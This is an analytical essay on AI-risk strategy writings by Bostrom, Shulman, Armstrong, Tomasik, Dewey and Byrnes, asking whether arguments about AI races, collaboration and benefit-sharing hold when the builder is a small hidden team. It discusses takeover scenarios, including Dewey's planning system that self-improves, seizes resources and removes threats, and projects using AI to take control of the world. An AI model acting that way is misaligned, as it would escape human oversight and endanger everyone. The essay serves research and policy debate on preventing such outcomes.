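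On this account, the people who start an intelligence explosion may not be trying to start one. Outsiders waiting for a machine with ordinary human abilities may also be watching for the wrong sign, because a system could be excellent at programming but poor at influencing people. But Yudkowsky allowed that machines might not be able to usefully improve themselves until they are as good as human computer scientists. People would have to do nearly all the work until then, which would favour a big research staff and give observers more time.

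### States as builders

Other writers started from international politics. In a short conference paper, *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) took up a dispute over regulation. Some authors wanted governments to slow the field down to allow time to make intelligent machines safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman discussed how intelligent machines differ from nuclear weapons.

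In an extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong (2011), two of the three researchers behind the race model, imagine a state setting up its own Manhattan Project for AI, so that no other country has comparable systems for months or even years. They worried that the leader could use its early access to speed up all its research, and be many generations of technology ahead by the time its rivals caught up. They did not expect military drones or other weapons to be decisive, since a country that lagged slightly could still rely on older weapons, including nuclear ones.

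The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs four, three, eight and four years apart, although the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman and Armstrong infer that states could be months or years apart in AI too, long enough for the first to disarm the rest. Like Bostrom's table of Cold War races, this evidence covers only states, so it offers little help in judging whether a company might come first. A reader of the abstract asked whether corporations should be considered too, and gave IBM as an example.

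Some writers of the period preferred an international agreement that would avoid a race, allow stricter safety measures, and share the benefits among all the powers. They thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk, because ordinary progress in AI was so valuable. Even a limited agreement would be hard to verify, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member country. Sanctions can follow a secret nuclear test, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish.

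The hidden builder here is a government breaking a treaty. In Bostrom's terms, its building team might be very small, but its sponsoring group is an entire state, which can pay for the computers and protect the staff. Shulman and Armstrong saw one way around the verification problem. If the first advanced systems gave some powers a decisive lead without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on.

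Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, argued more directly that governments would take control. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, updated until 2016), he thought the American military would eventually confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the government network that preceded the Internet, as evidence that the United States can achieve technical breakthroughs when it tries. He also quoted Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, who expected governments to "out-resource any private company" once they took superhuman AI seriously.

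Tomasik listed three ways an AI project might avoid nationalization. The AI might take off before anyone realized what was coming, its developers might stay hidden long enough, or they might move to a country where no government could seize their work. He thought hiding would become harder as surveillance improved. Even without nationalization, he expected governments to work closely with the leading company.

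Tomasik was also unusual in worrying that if governments came to share his assumption of an AI race, they might start one earlier. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, and they agreed that the United States would not prevent the creation of advanced AI, because a foreign power might then get there first. One conversation doesn't show what a government would do, but the military people in this one readily thought of a race. Tomasik still favoured open discussion, because the idea was already in popular films and governments that thought about AI decades in advance would have more time to negotiate. He added that most AI research at the time seemed to be public, so a country would not lose much by waiting.

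His remedies were better verification, stronger international institutions, less nationalism and, in the long run, some form of global government. He was not confident in them. He quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from developing a new technology that it wanted and could develop while the agreement lasted.

Although Tomasik believed that states would control AI, he suspected that donors would do more good by funding research like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute than by promoting international cooperation. He recommended cooperation chiefly to donors who didn't want to fund the institute, and as a more mainstream cause.

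### Many projects, one after another

Daniel Dewey, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked how the danger could end. His talk *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014) described an accident in which someone misuses a very powerful planning system, which then tries to improve itself, acquire resources and remove threats, with side effects that spread across the world. Such an accident becomes likely over many uses, even though any single use might be safe.

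Dewey (2015) argues in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if each project carries some risk, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk. With a 5% risk per project, the chance of surviving ten projects is about 60%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 8%. Halving the risk per project slows the decline, but the chance still falls to about 8% after a hundred projects.

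Dewey concluded that a workable strategy must allow for governments that nationalize, regulate or restrict projects. It must also deal with projects that can't or won't spend what the control problem requires, which could be small teams without money or rich organizations in a hurry. He assumes only that there will be many builders, not that they will all be of one kind.

He found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts in the world on its own judgment and prevents later disasters, a project that uses a more limited AI to become powerful enough to stop other projects, and a decisive advantage gained from a different technology. Only the first needs agreement among many countries. A single government or company could in principle attempt any of the others, and succeeding would amount to taking control of the world.

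### What chapter 15 tells people to do

In chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (pp. 255–260), Bostrom advises people who share his concern to work on problems that need solving before the intelligence explosion, and to leave some of the oldest questions in philosophy to the more capable minds that may come after it. The work should also be likely to help in many scenarios and be acceptable from many moral points of view. Finally, a little extra effort should make a noticeable difference, which makes world peace a poor choice because so many people already work on it.

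Strategic analysis and capacity-building best meet these standards. Bostrom uses "strategic analysis" to mean looking for considerations that could overturn a whole plan. Someone who misses one may be like a soldier fighting bravely for the wrong side. Capacity-building means creating a group of researchers and donors who take the future seriously and can move their money when priorities change. Bostrom wants the first donors to be shrewd and altruistic, because they might shape the field's culture before people with more ordinary motives arrive. He would give up some early technical progress to recruit people who care about safety.

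Bostrom then recommends technical research on the control problem, but warns that some of it would also help people build more capable systems. He wants AI researchers to adopt good safety practices, publicly commit to safety, endorse the common good principle, and promise to do more as superintelligence gets closer. He admits "pious words" don't make a technology safe, but hopes people who say such things will gradually come to believe them.

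Bostrom imagines a project that has spent "millions of dollars and years of toil" on a prototype AI. The prototype is finally making progress when someone discovers that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He asks whether the project would abandon its work or make excuses to continue. He would trust a project that abandoned its work far more, but thinks such an institution is hard to create.

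The budget of millions in Bostrom's example is weak evidence of the kind of builder he expected. It would suit a small company or a university laboratory better than a national programme, but he is illustrating a test of character, which a state project could fail just as easily. He compares humanity to a crowd of children, each with a separate trigger for the same bomb, one of whom is bound to press theirs. That image fits either kind of builder. He assumes there will be several builders and doesn't say how big they are.

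His advice in the chapter is for people who will supply money, research and good judgment, in the hope that whoever builds a superintelligence will use them. He never tells concerned readers to build one themselves. This advice fits his view that private groups have the most influence while governments are paying little attention.

### Winning the race as a safety strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute stated a similar general aim when it was called the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) describes the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. That purpose would be consistent with everything in chapter 15, including leaving others to build superintelligence.

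In the institute's 2013 report, Yudkowsky presents a "nice" project that stays ahead of its rivals as one way to reach a good outcome. The passage doesn't say that the institute would run such a project itself. But the project would require more of supporters than Bostrom's advice in chapter 15 does, because at some point they would have to pay for computers and researchers good enough to beat everyone else.

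The two strategies also differ in how they handle dangerous knowledge. Bostrom worried that safety work might speed up AI as a side effect, and advised caution where it did. A nice project would have to advance AI on purpose, and its competitors might steal or copy what it learned. Its supporters could answer that someone will win anyway, so the winner had better be careful. The strength of that answer depends on how likely the project is to finish first. A project that had a 5% chance of winning but made every rival hurry could easily do more harm than good.

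### Sorting the texts

None of these writers simply assumes that a few people will build superintelligence, though Yudkowsky comes closest in his report. The table sorts the writers by the kind of builder they expect.

| Text | Expected builder | Could it stay hidden? | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Armstrong | Large: a state project | Yes, because inspections would be so hard | A treaty with shared benefits |
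| Tomasik | Large: a government, or a company working with one | Possibly, but less easily over time | Cooperation between states, and safety research |
| Hanson's posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky | A large community of builders and users | Not for long, because information leaks | Sharing and common standards |
| Yudkowsky | Open: a few leading projects of unstated size | Its methods could | A careful project with a big lead |
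| Dewey | Open: many projects, perhaps including national ones | Not specified | International coordination, or one project able to stop the rest |
| Bostrom, chapter 15 | Open: several builders | Not specified | Analysis, donors, safety research and public commitments |

The 2009 arms-control paper is about competition between jurisdictions, so it belongs with the texts that emphasize states, although differences in national rules could matter just as much to a private developer. Hanson is harder to place because he didn't predict a huge laboratory either, and would have expected even a well-funded one to depend on thousands of improvements made elsewhere.

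## Do the arguments hold if the builder is a small hidden team?

Few of these writers committed to a builder of a particular size, so this section considers how much Bostrom's four arguments depend on size. In one extreme case, a handful of large laboratories lead the field, and governments and rivals know them all. In the other, dozens of groups of two to ten people work on ordinary computers, and nobody outside a group suspects it exists. A real field would probably contain some of each, but the extremes make it easier to see which arguments need a builder that other people can find.

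### Racing against strangers

Bostrom's argument about races requires only that a project fears being overtaken and can go faster by taking less care. Even a project without competitors can race (p. 246), so suspecting hidden rivals is enough. Hidden teams may hurry more than visible labs do, because a team that can't see its rivals never learns that it has time to spare.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough comparison. The figures below assume full enmity, and μ again stands for how much capability matters compared with cutting precautions.

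Ten hidden teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of μ/10, where a higher μ means that a team's insight counts for more. If μ is 1, they choose 0.1 and run a 90% risk of disaster, compared with 67% for two labs that know each other's capabilities. If μ is 5, they choose 0.5 and run a 50% risk, compared with 19% for the two labs.

| Race | Risk at μ = 1 | Risk at μ = 5 |
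|---|---|---|
| Two labs, everyone knows all capabilities | 67% | 19% |
| Two teams, nobody knows any capability | 50% | 0% |
| Ten teams, everyone knows all capabilities | 91% | 58% |
| Ten teams, each knows only its own | 91% | 55% |
| Ten teams, nobody knows any capability | 90% | 50% |

The hidden teams are more dangerous because there are more of them, not because they are secret. At μ = 1, hiding the two labs' capabilities would lower their risk from 67% to 50%, and adding eight more hidden teams would then raise it to 90%. Fewer than ten teams are enough to cancel the benefit of secrecy. Three hidden teams are as dangerous as two visible labs at μ = 1, and seven are more dangerous than two visible labs at μ = 5.

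A few people who have worked together for years can probably judge their own talent but not that of strangers. This is the case in the fourth row of the table, where the risk is only slightly higher than in the last row.

Once μ passes about 9, the comparison reverses, and ten hidden teams that know nothing run less risk than two visible labs. People who expect a small team to win usually think that one insight will decide the race, which suggests a large μ. If they are right about the technology, the race is less dangerous for that reason, even though the number of teams adds to the danger.

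Hidden teams also have to guess how many rivals they have, and in the model the guess determines how careful they are. If ten teams each believe they have a single rival, they choose a safety level of 0.5 at μ = 1, and the risk is 50% instead of 90%. If two teams each believe they are in a race of ten, the risk is 90%. False rumours of secret projects could therefore raise the risk.

Secrecy can also make a race less hasty. One reader in *Superintelligence 28* thought that developers could hide most of the later stages of an AI project from opponents who would make rash decisions if they knew. The reader contrasted this with brain emulations, which might be copies of one another and would know at once that a race was under way.

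The model leaves out several things that matter more for hidden teams than for labs. It draws every team's capability from the same range, so it can't represent a billion-dollar company competing with three people in a flat. It assumes every team can choose to be safe, but a small team may lack the people for safety work or not know what it involves. It also counts only the winner's precautions, though ten teams running risky experiments might cause several accidents before anyone wins. The percentages are useful for comparing cases, but they are not forecasts.

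### Partners who can't find each other

Collaboration requires more than a race does. Projects that want to merge must know about one another, and each must be able to check that the others have stopped working separately. A few researchers could agree informally to pool their efforts, but they would first have to meet.

In the race model, a merger between visible labs reduces the risk only slightly if many hidden teams remain outside it. Suppose two known labs and eight hidden teams are competing, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If the labs merge, nine competitors remain, and the risk falls from 90% to 89% at μ = 1, or from 50% to 44% at μ = 5. If the two labs had been alone, the merger would have ended the race. This calculation treats the merged lab as no stronger than either of its parts. It might instead get so far ahead that the hidden teams hardly matter,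 which is why Bostrom thought a rich joint project could work without finding every rival (p. 86).

Secrecy affects each of the benefits Bostrom lists on page 249 differently. Projects can't agree to hurry less, or to spend more on safety, with people they have never heard of. A hidden team can still learn about control from publications, but others learn nothing from the team because it won't publish its own discoveries. The danger of war between projects mostly disappears because nobody can attack a laboratory they can't find, although a government that suspects a secret project might attack the wrong place. Wider sharing of the gains depends on the winners' generosity, because a hidden team has few sponsors and no public oversight.

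Hidden teams can't cross-invest because they have no shares to sell. But cross-investment reduces risk in the model by lowering enmity, and people can care about a rival's success without owning part of it. If each of the ten hidden teams thought a rival's success was half as good as its own, the risk would fall from 90% to 80% at μ = 1 and from 50% to zero at μ = 5. Shared aims can therefore partly substitute for a contract.

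Collaboration requires that the builder be visible, but a visible builder can still be small. The software developer who criticized Bostrom's international project in *Superintelligence 28* suggested that people who worry about AI should start a company now to write safety-critical software, such as software for piloting killer drones. They might spend half their time writing code and the other half improving their methods for avoiding bugs, so that an experienced team would be ready when it became possible to build a safe superintelligence. Such a company might have only twenty employees, but it would have customers and a track record, so a larger project could find it and negotiate with it.

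### Safety research travels further than restraint

Bostrom's strategy of differential technological development is to speed up safety research and slow down dangerous work, but only the first part works for a hidden team. The team can benefit from faster safety research by reading what others publish, even if no one knows the team exists. Slowing down dangerous work succeeds only with people whom funders or governments can influence.

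Suppose two visible labs and eight hidden teams are all equally likely to finish first. A lab's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hidden team's has a 60% chance. The overall risk is then 52%. If governments stop both labs but can't find the hidden teams, a hidden team will finish first, and the risk rises to 60%. If researchers instead publish a method that halves the risk for whoever uses it, and both labs and half of the hidden teams adopt it, the risk falls to 38%.

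These invented numbers understate the case for restraint because they ignore the delay it might bring. Large labs would probably finish sooner than small teams, so stopping them might add years for safety work. If that time brought the hidden teams' risk below 52%, stopping the labs would be worthwhile even though the remaining builders would be less careful.

Publishing safety work also helps only if the method applies to a design its inventors have never seen, a few people can carry it out, and the hidden teams want to use it. General findings about how to test a system are more likely to meet these conditions than a procedure that needs hundreds of staff.

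Hidden teams build mostly on published work, so the restraint most likely to affect them is for others to publish less about making AI more capable. Bostrom touches on this in chapter 15, where he wants leading projects to be able to keep sensitive information secret and remarks that academics are used to sharing their results widely (p. 258).

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that governments could enforce this kind of restraint. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the path to superintelligence runs through researchers who experiment with small models and post the results online. He considers regulation of that activity so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He adds that campaigns against today's large language models could help researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful, because those researchers can agree that language models are bad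 and present their own work as the safe alternative.

### A promise nobody hears

People can follow a moral norm even if no inspector ever visits them. A programmer working alone can adopt the common good principle without persuading a board or answering to shareholders. Bostrom's argument from the size of the prize also applies, as long as the programmer has ordinary tastes.

If a programmer working in secret promised to share the gains, nobody else could tell whether the promise was sincere. A secret promise can't win supporters or persuade rivals to slow down. A small team also has fewer people who could expose a plan to keep all the gains. If each member had an independent 1% chance of exposing such a plan, somebody would almost certainly do so in a project of 500 people, while in a team of five the chance would be about 5%.

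A team might hide for legitimate reasons, such as fear of theft or nationalization, but people who reject the norm have an additional reason to hide. Hidden teams would therefore probably follow the norm less faithfully than the field as a whole. Bostrom hopes that people who say the right things will gradually come to believe them (p. 259), but this applies only to people who have endorsed the norm to others, and a hidden team may never have done so.

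The windfall clause hardly applies to a hidden team, because it depends on a firm whose accounts outsiders can read. The team might not even make a profit before it succeeds. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have sold, or perhaps even used, the weaker systems that led to it. The winners would then gain power directly, but the clause covers only money.

### The four arguments side by side

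The table sets out what each argument requires and how it fares with each kind of builder.

| Argument | What must be true | A few large visible projects | Many small hidden teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race makes AI more dangerous | Builders fear being overtaken and can gain speed by taking less care | Holds, and a close rival in plain view can make the danger worse | Holds, because fear of unseen rivals is enough, though less strongly if one insight decides the race |
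| Projects should collaborate | Builders can find one another and check that their partners keep their word | Possible, but mistrust makes it difficult | Mostly fails, though shared aims and published ideas about control still help |
| Protective technologies should come first | Someone can change when technologies arrive | Funders can speed up safety, and governments can restrict chips and data centres | Safety research can reach the teams, but restrictions mostly can't |
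| Superintelligence should serve everyone | Builders accept the norm, and others can tell whether they keep it | Charters and contracts can record a promise, but a winner may become too strong to hold to it | Individuals can accept the norm, but nobody can check, and the windfall clause has no profits to act on |

### Two readings of the book

Many of Bostrom's remedies would not reach hidden teams, so it matters which kind of builder he had in mind. On one reading, his strategy chapters are about states and firms. Almost every page of the collaboration section in chapter 14 supports this reading. He explains how a race could turn violent using two rival nations, and afterwards mentions corporate labs and academic teams as "smaller entities" (p. 249). Most of the collaborators he discusses are corporations and states, and he applies the windfall clause to both.

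Miles Brundage read the section this way in *Superintelligence 28*. The racers in his comments are firms and governments, and he does not discuss hidden teams in his criticism.

On the other reading, the core of the book is an older story in which a few people switch on a machine and lose control of it, and the policy is an addition. The evidence is mostly in the earlier chapters, where Bostrom describes a seed AI that might do nothing impressive until its last component is in place, and doesn't rule out a lone hacker as the builder. There is a trace of the story in chapter 15 too, where he warns that some experiments, especially with programs that improve themselves, may need safeguards against "an accidental takeoff" (p. 259). A laboratory could have that kind of accident without being rich or in a race.

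In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, discussed a similar story, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario. In it, AI changes the world fairly little until one group produces a single system with the general abilities of a human mind, and that system quickly becomes far more capable. Garfinkel was concerned that the classic arguments, chiefly those in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, relied on a huge jump in one system's abilities, and he didn't think it was clear that people should expect such a jump. If AI improves gradually, developers will see smaller failures first and have a reason to correct them.

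Garfinkel's criticism concerns the jump, not the size of the team, since a company with five thousand employees could also produce a brain in a box. It also applies to some parts of the book more than others, because Bostrom didn't rule out a slow takeoff. Still, Garfinkel does identify a gap in the reasoning. Bostrom's takeoff equations show that a system clever enough to improve itself might speed up progress dramatically, but not that this would begin suddenly or happen inside one system instead of across a whole industry.

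Byrnes accepts most of an older view that he associates especially with Yudkowsky. By his account, people ten or twenty years ago often discussed a small team whose system would go from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He also reports that Paul Christiano has cited Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligence would come from a small group rather than a large industry as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. Byrnes and Christiano thus both attribute the small-team prediction to Yudkowsky, and neither's argument depends on Bostrom having made it.

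### Why Byrnes still expects a small team

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He expects that language models will never get there but a different kind of algorithm will. He doesn't argue for the claim about language models in *Foom & Doom 1*, and in 2025 he thought events would settle it quite soon.

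Byrnes's evidence for the different algorithm is the human brain. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with that one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the savannah. Neuroscientists still can't explain how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, makes this possible. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered.

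An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but points out that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and a proof might turn out to be short and elegant.

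Byrnes guesses, from his views about how the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card could train a system of this kind to human level, using about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten high-end chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Once the approach is doing anything impressive, he thinks the remaining work might take between zero and thirty person-years, which ten people could finish in three years or less. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress with language models, puts the remaining work at millions of person-years.

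If this is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and knowing the location of every large data centre would help only slightly. Byrnes can imagine only one kind of deliberate slowdown, in which a group or consortium that is far ahead keeps its algorithms secret and uses its lead for testing. He thinks this would add months at best. A collaboration that told its partners how the system worked would increase the danger if any of them leaked it. He therefore focuses on technical safety work that can be ready before the new approach looks important.

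He also answers Christiano's argument that small groups sell their inventions and so become visible. A team that needs little computing power doesn't need much revenue to pay for it. Its engineers would do better to improve the system than to turn the current version into a product, so outsiders might never see one.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that researchers would first have a weaker, less efficient version of the new algorithm, and that whoever owned the largest computers could make it useful earliest. They could also combine it with language models and train it on human examples, making the transition smoother still. The commenter expected someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, even a simple algorithm would probably favour the large labs.

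Byrnes and the commenter draw different lessons from AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and Byrnes thinks it needed very little more to become far better than any human. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If the skilled version cost $10,000 to train, the superhuman one would cost $300,000 to $3 million, which a small team might raise. If the skilled version cost $10 million, the superhuman one would cost $300 million to $3 billion, which only a large organization could pay. The disagreement is therefore largely about the cost of the first useful version, which nobody knows for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

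Byrnes's use of Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of progress is effort divided by recalcitrance (resistance to improvement), also helps in weighing the two readings. Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, so he thinks a few people could make very fast progress, even before the system starts to improve itself. By his account, people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think recalcitrance is high and rising steeply, but that effort will grow even faster. Ten units of effort against a recalcitrance of 1 give the same rate of progress as 10,000 units against a recalcitrance of 1,000.

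Bostrom's account of a sudden lead therefore applies equally well to a team in a basement and a billion-dollar laboratory. The second reading is right that the book's strategy rests on the sudden lead and that the policy follows from it. But it goes too far in treating the sudden lead as an idea about small teams, since Bostrom's example on page 82 requires only two projects six months apart, and he doesn't specify how many people work on them. The first reading describes chapter 14 better, but the remedies there reach a small team only if it is visible or willing to act on them without supervision.
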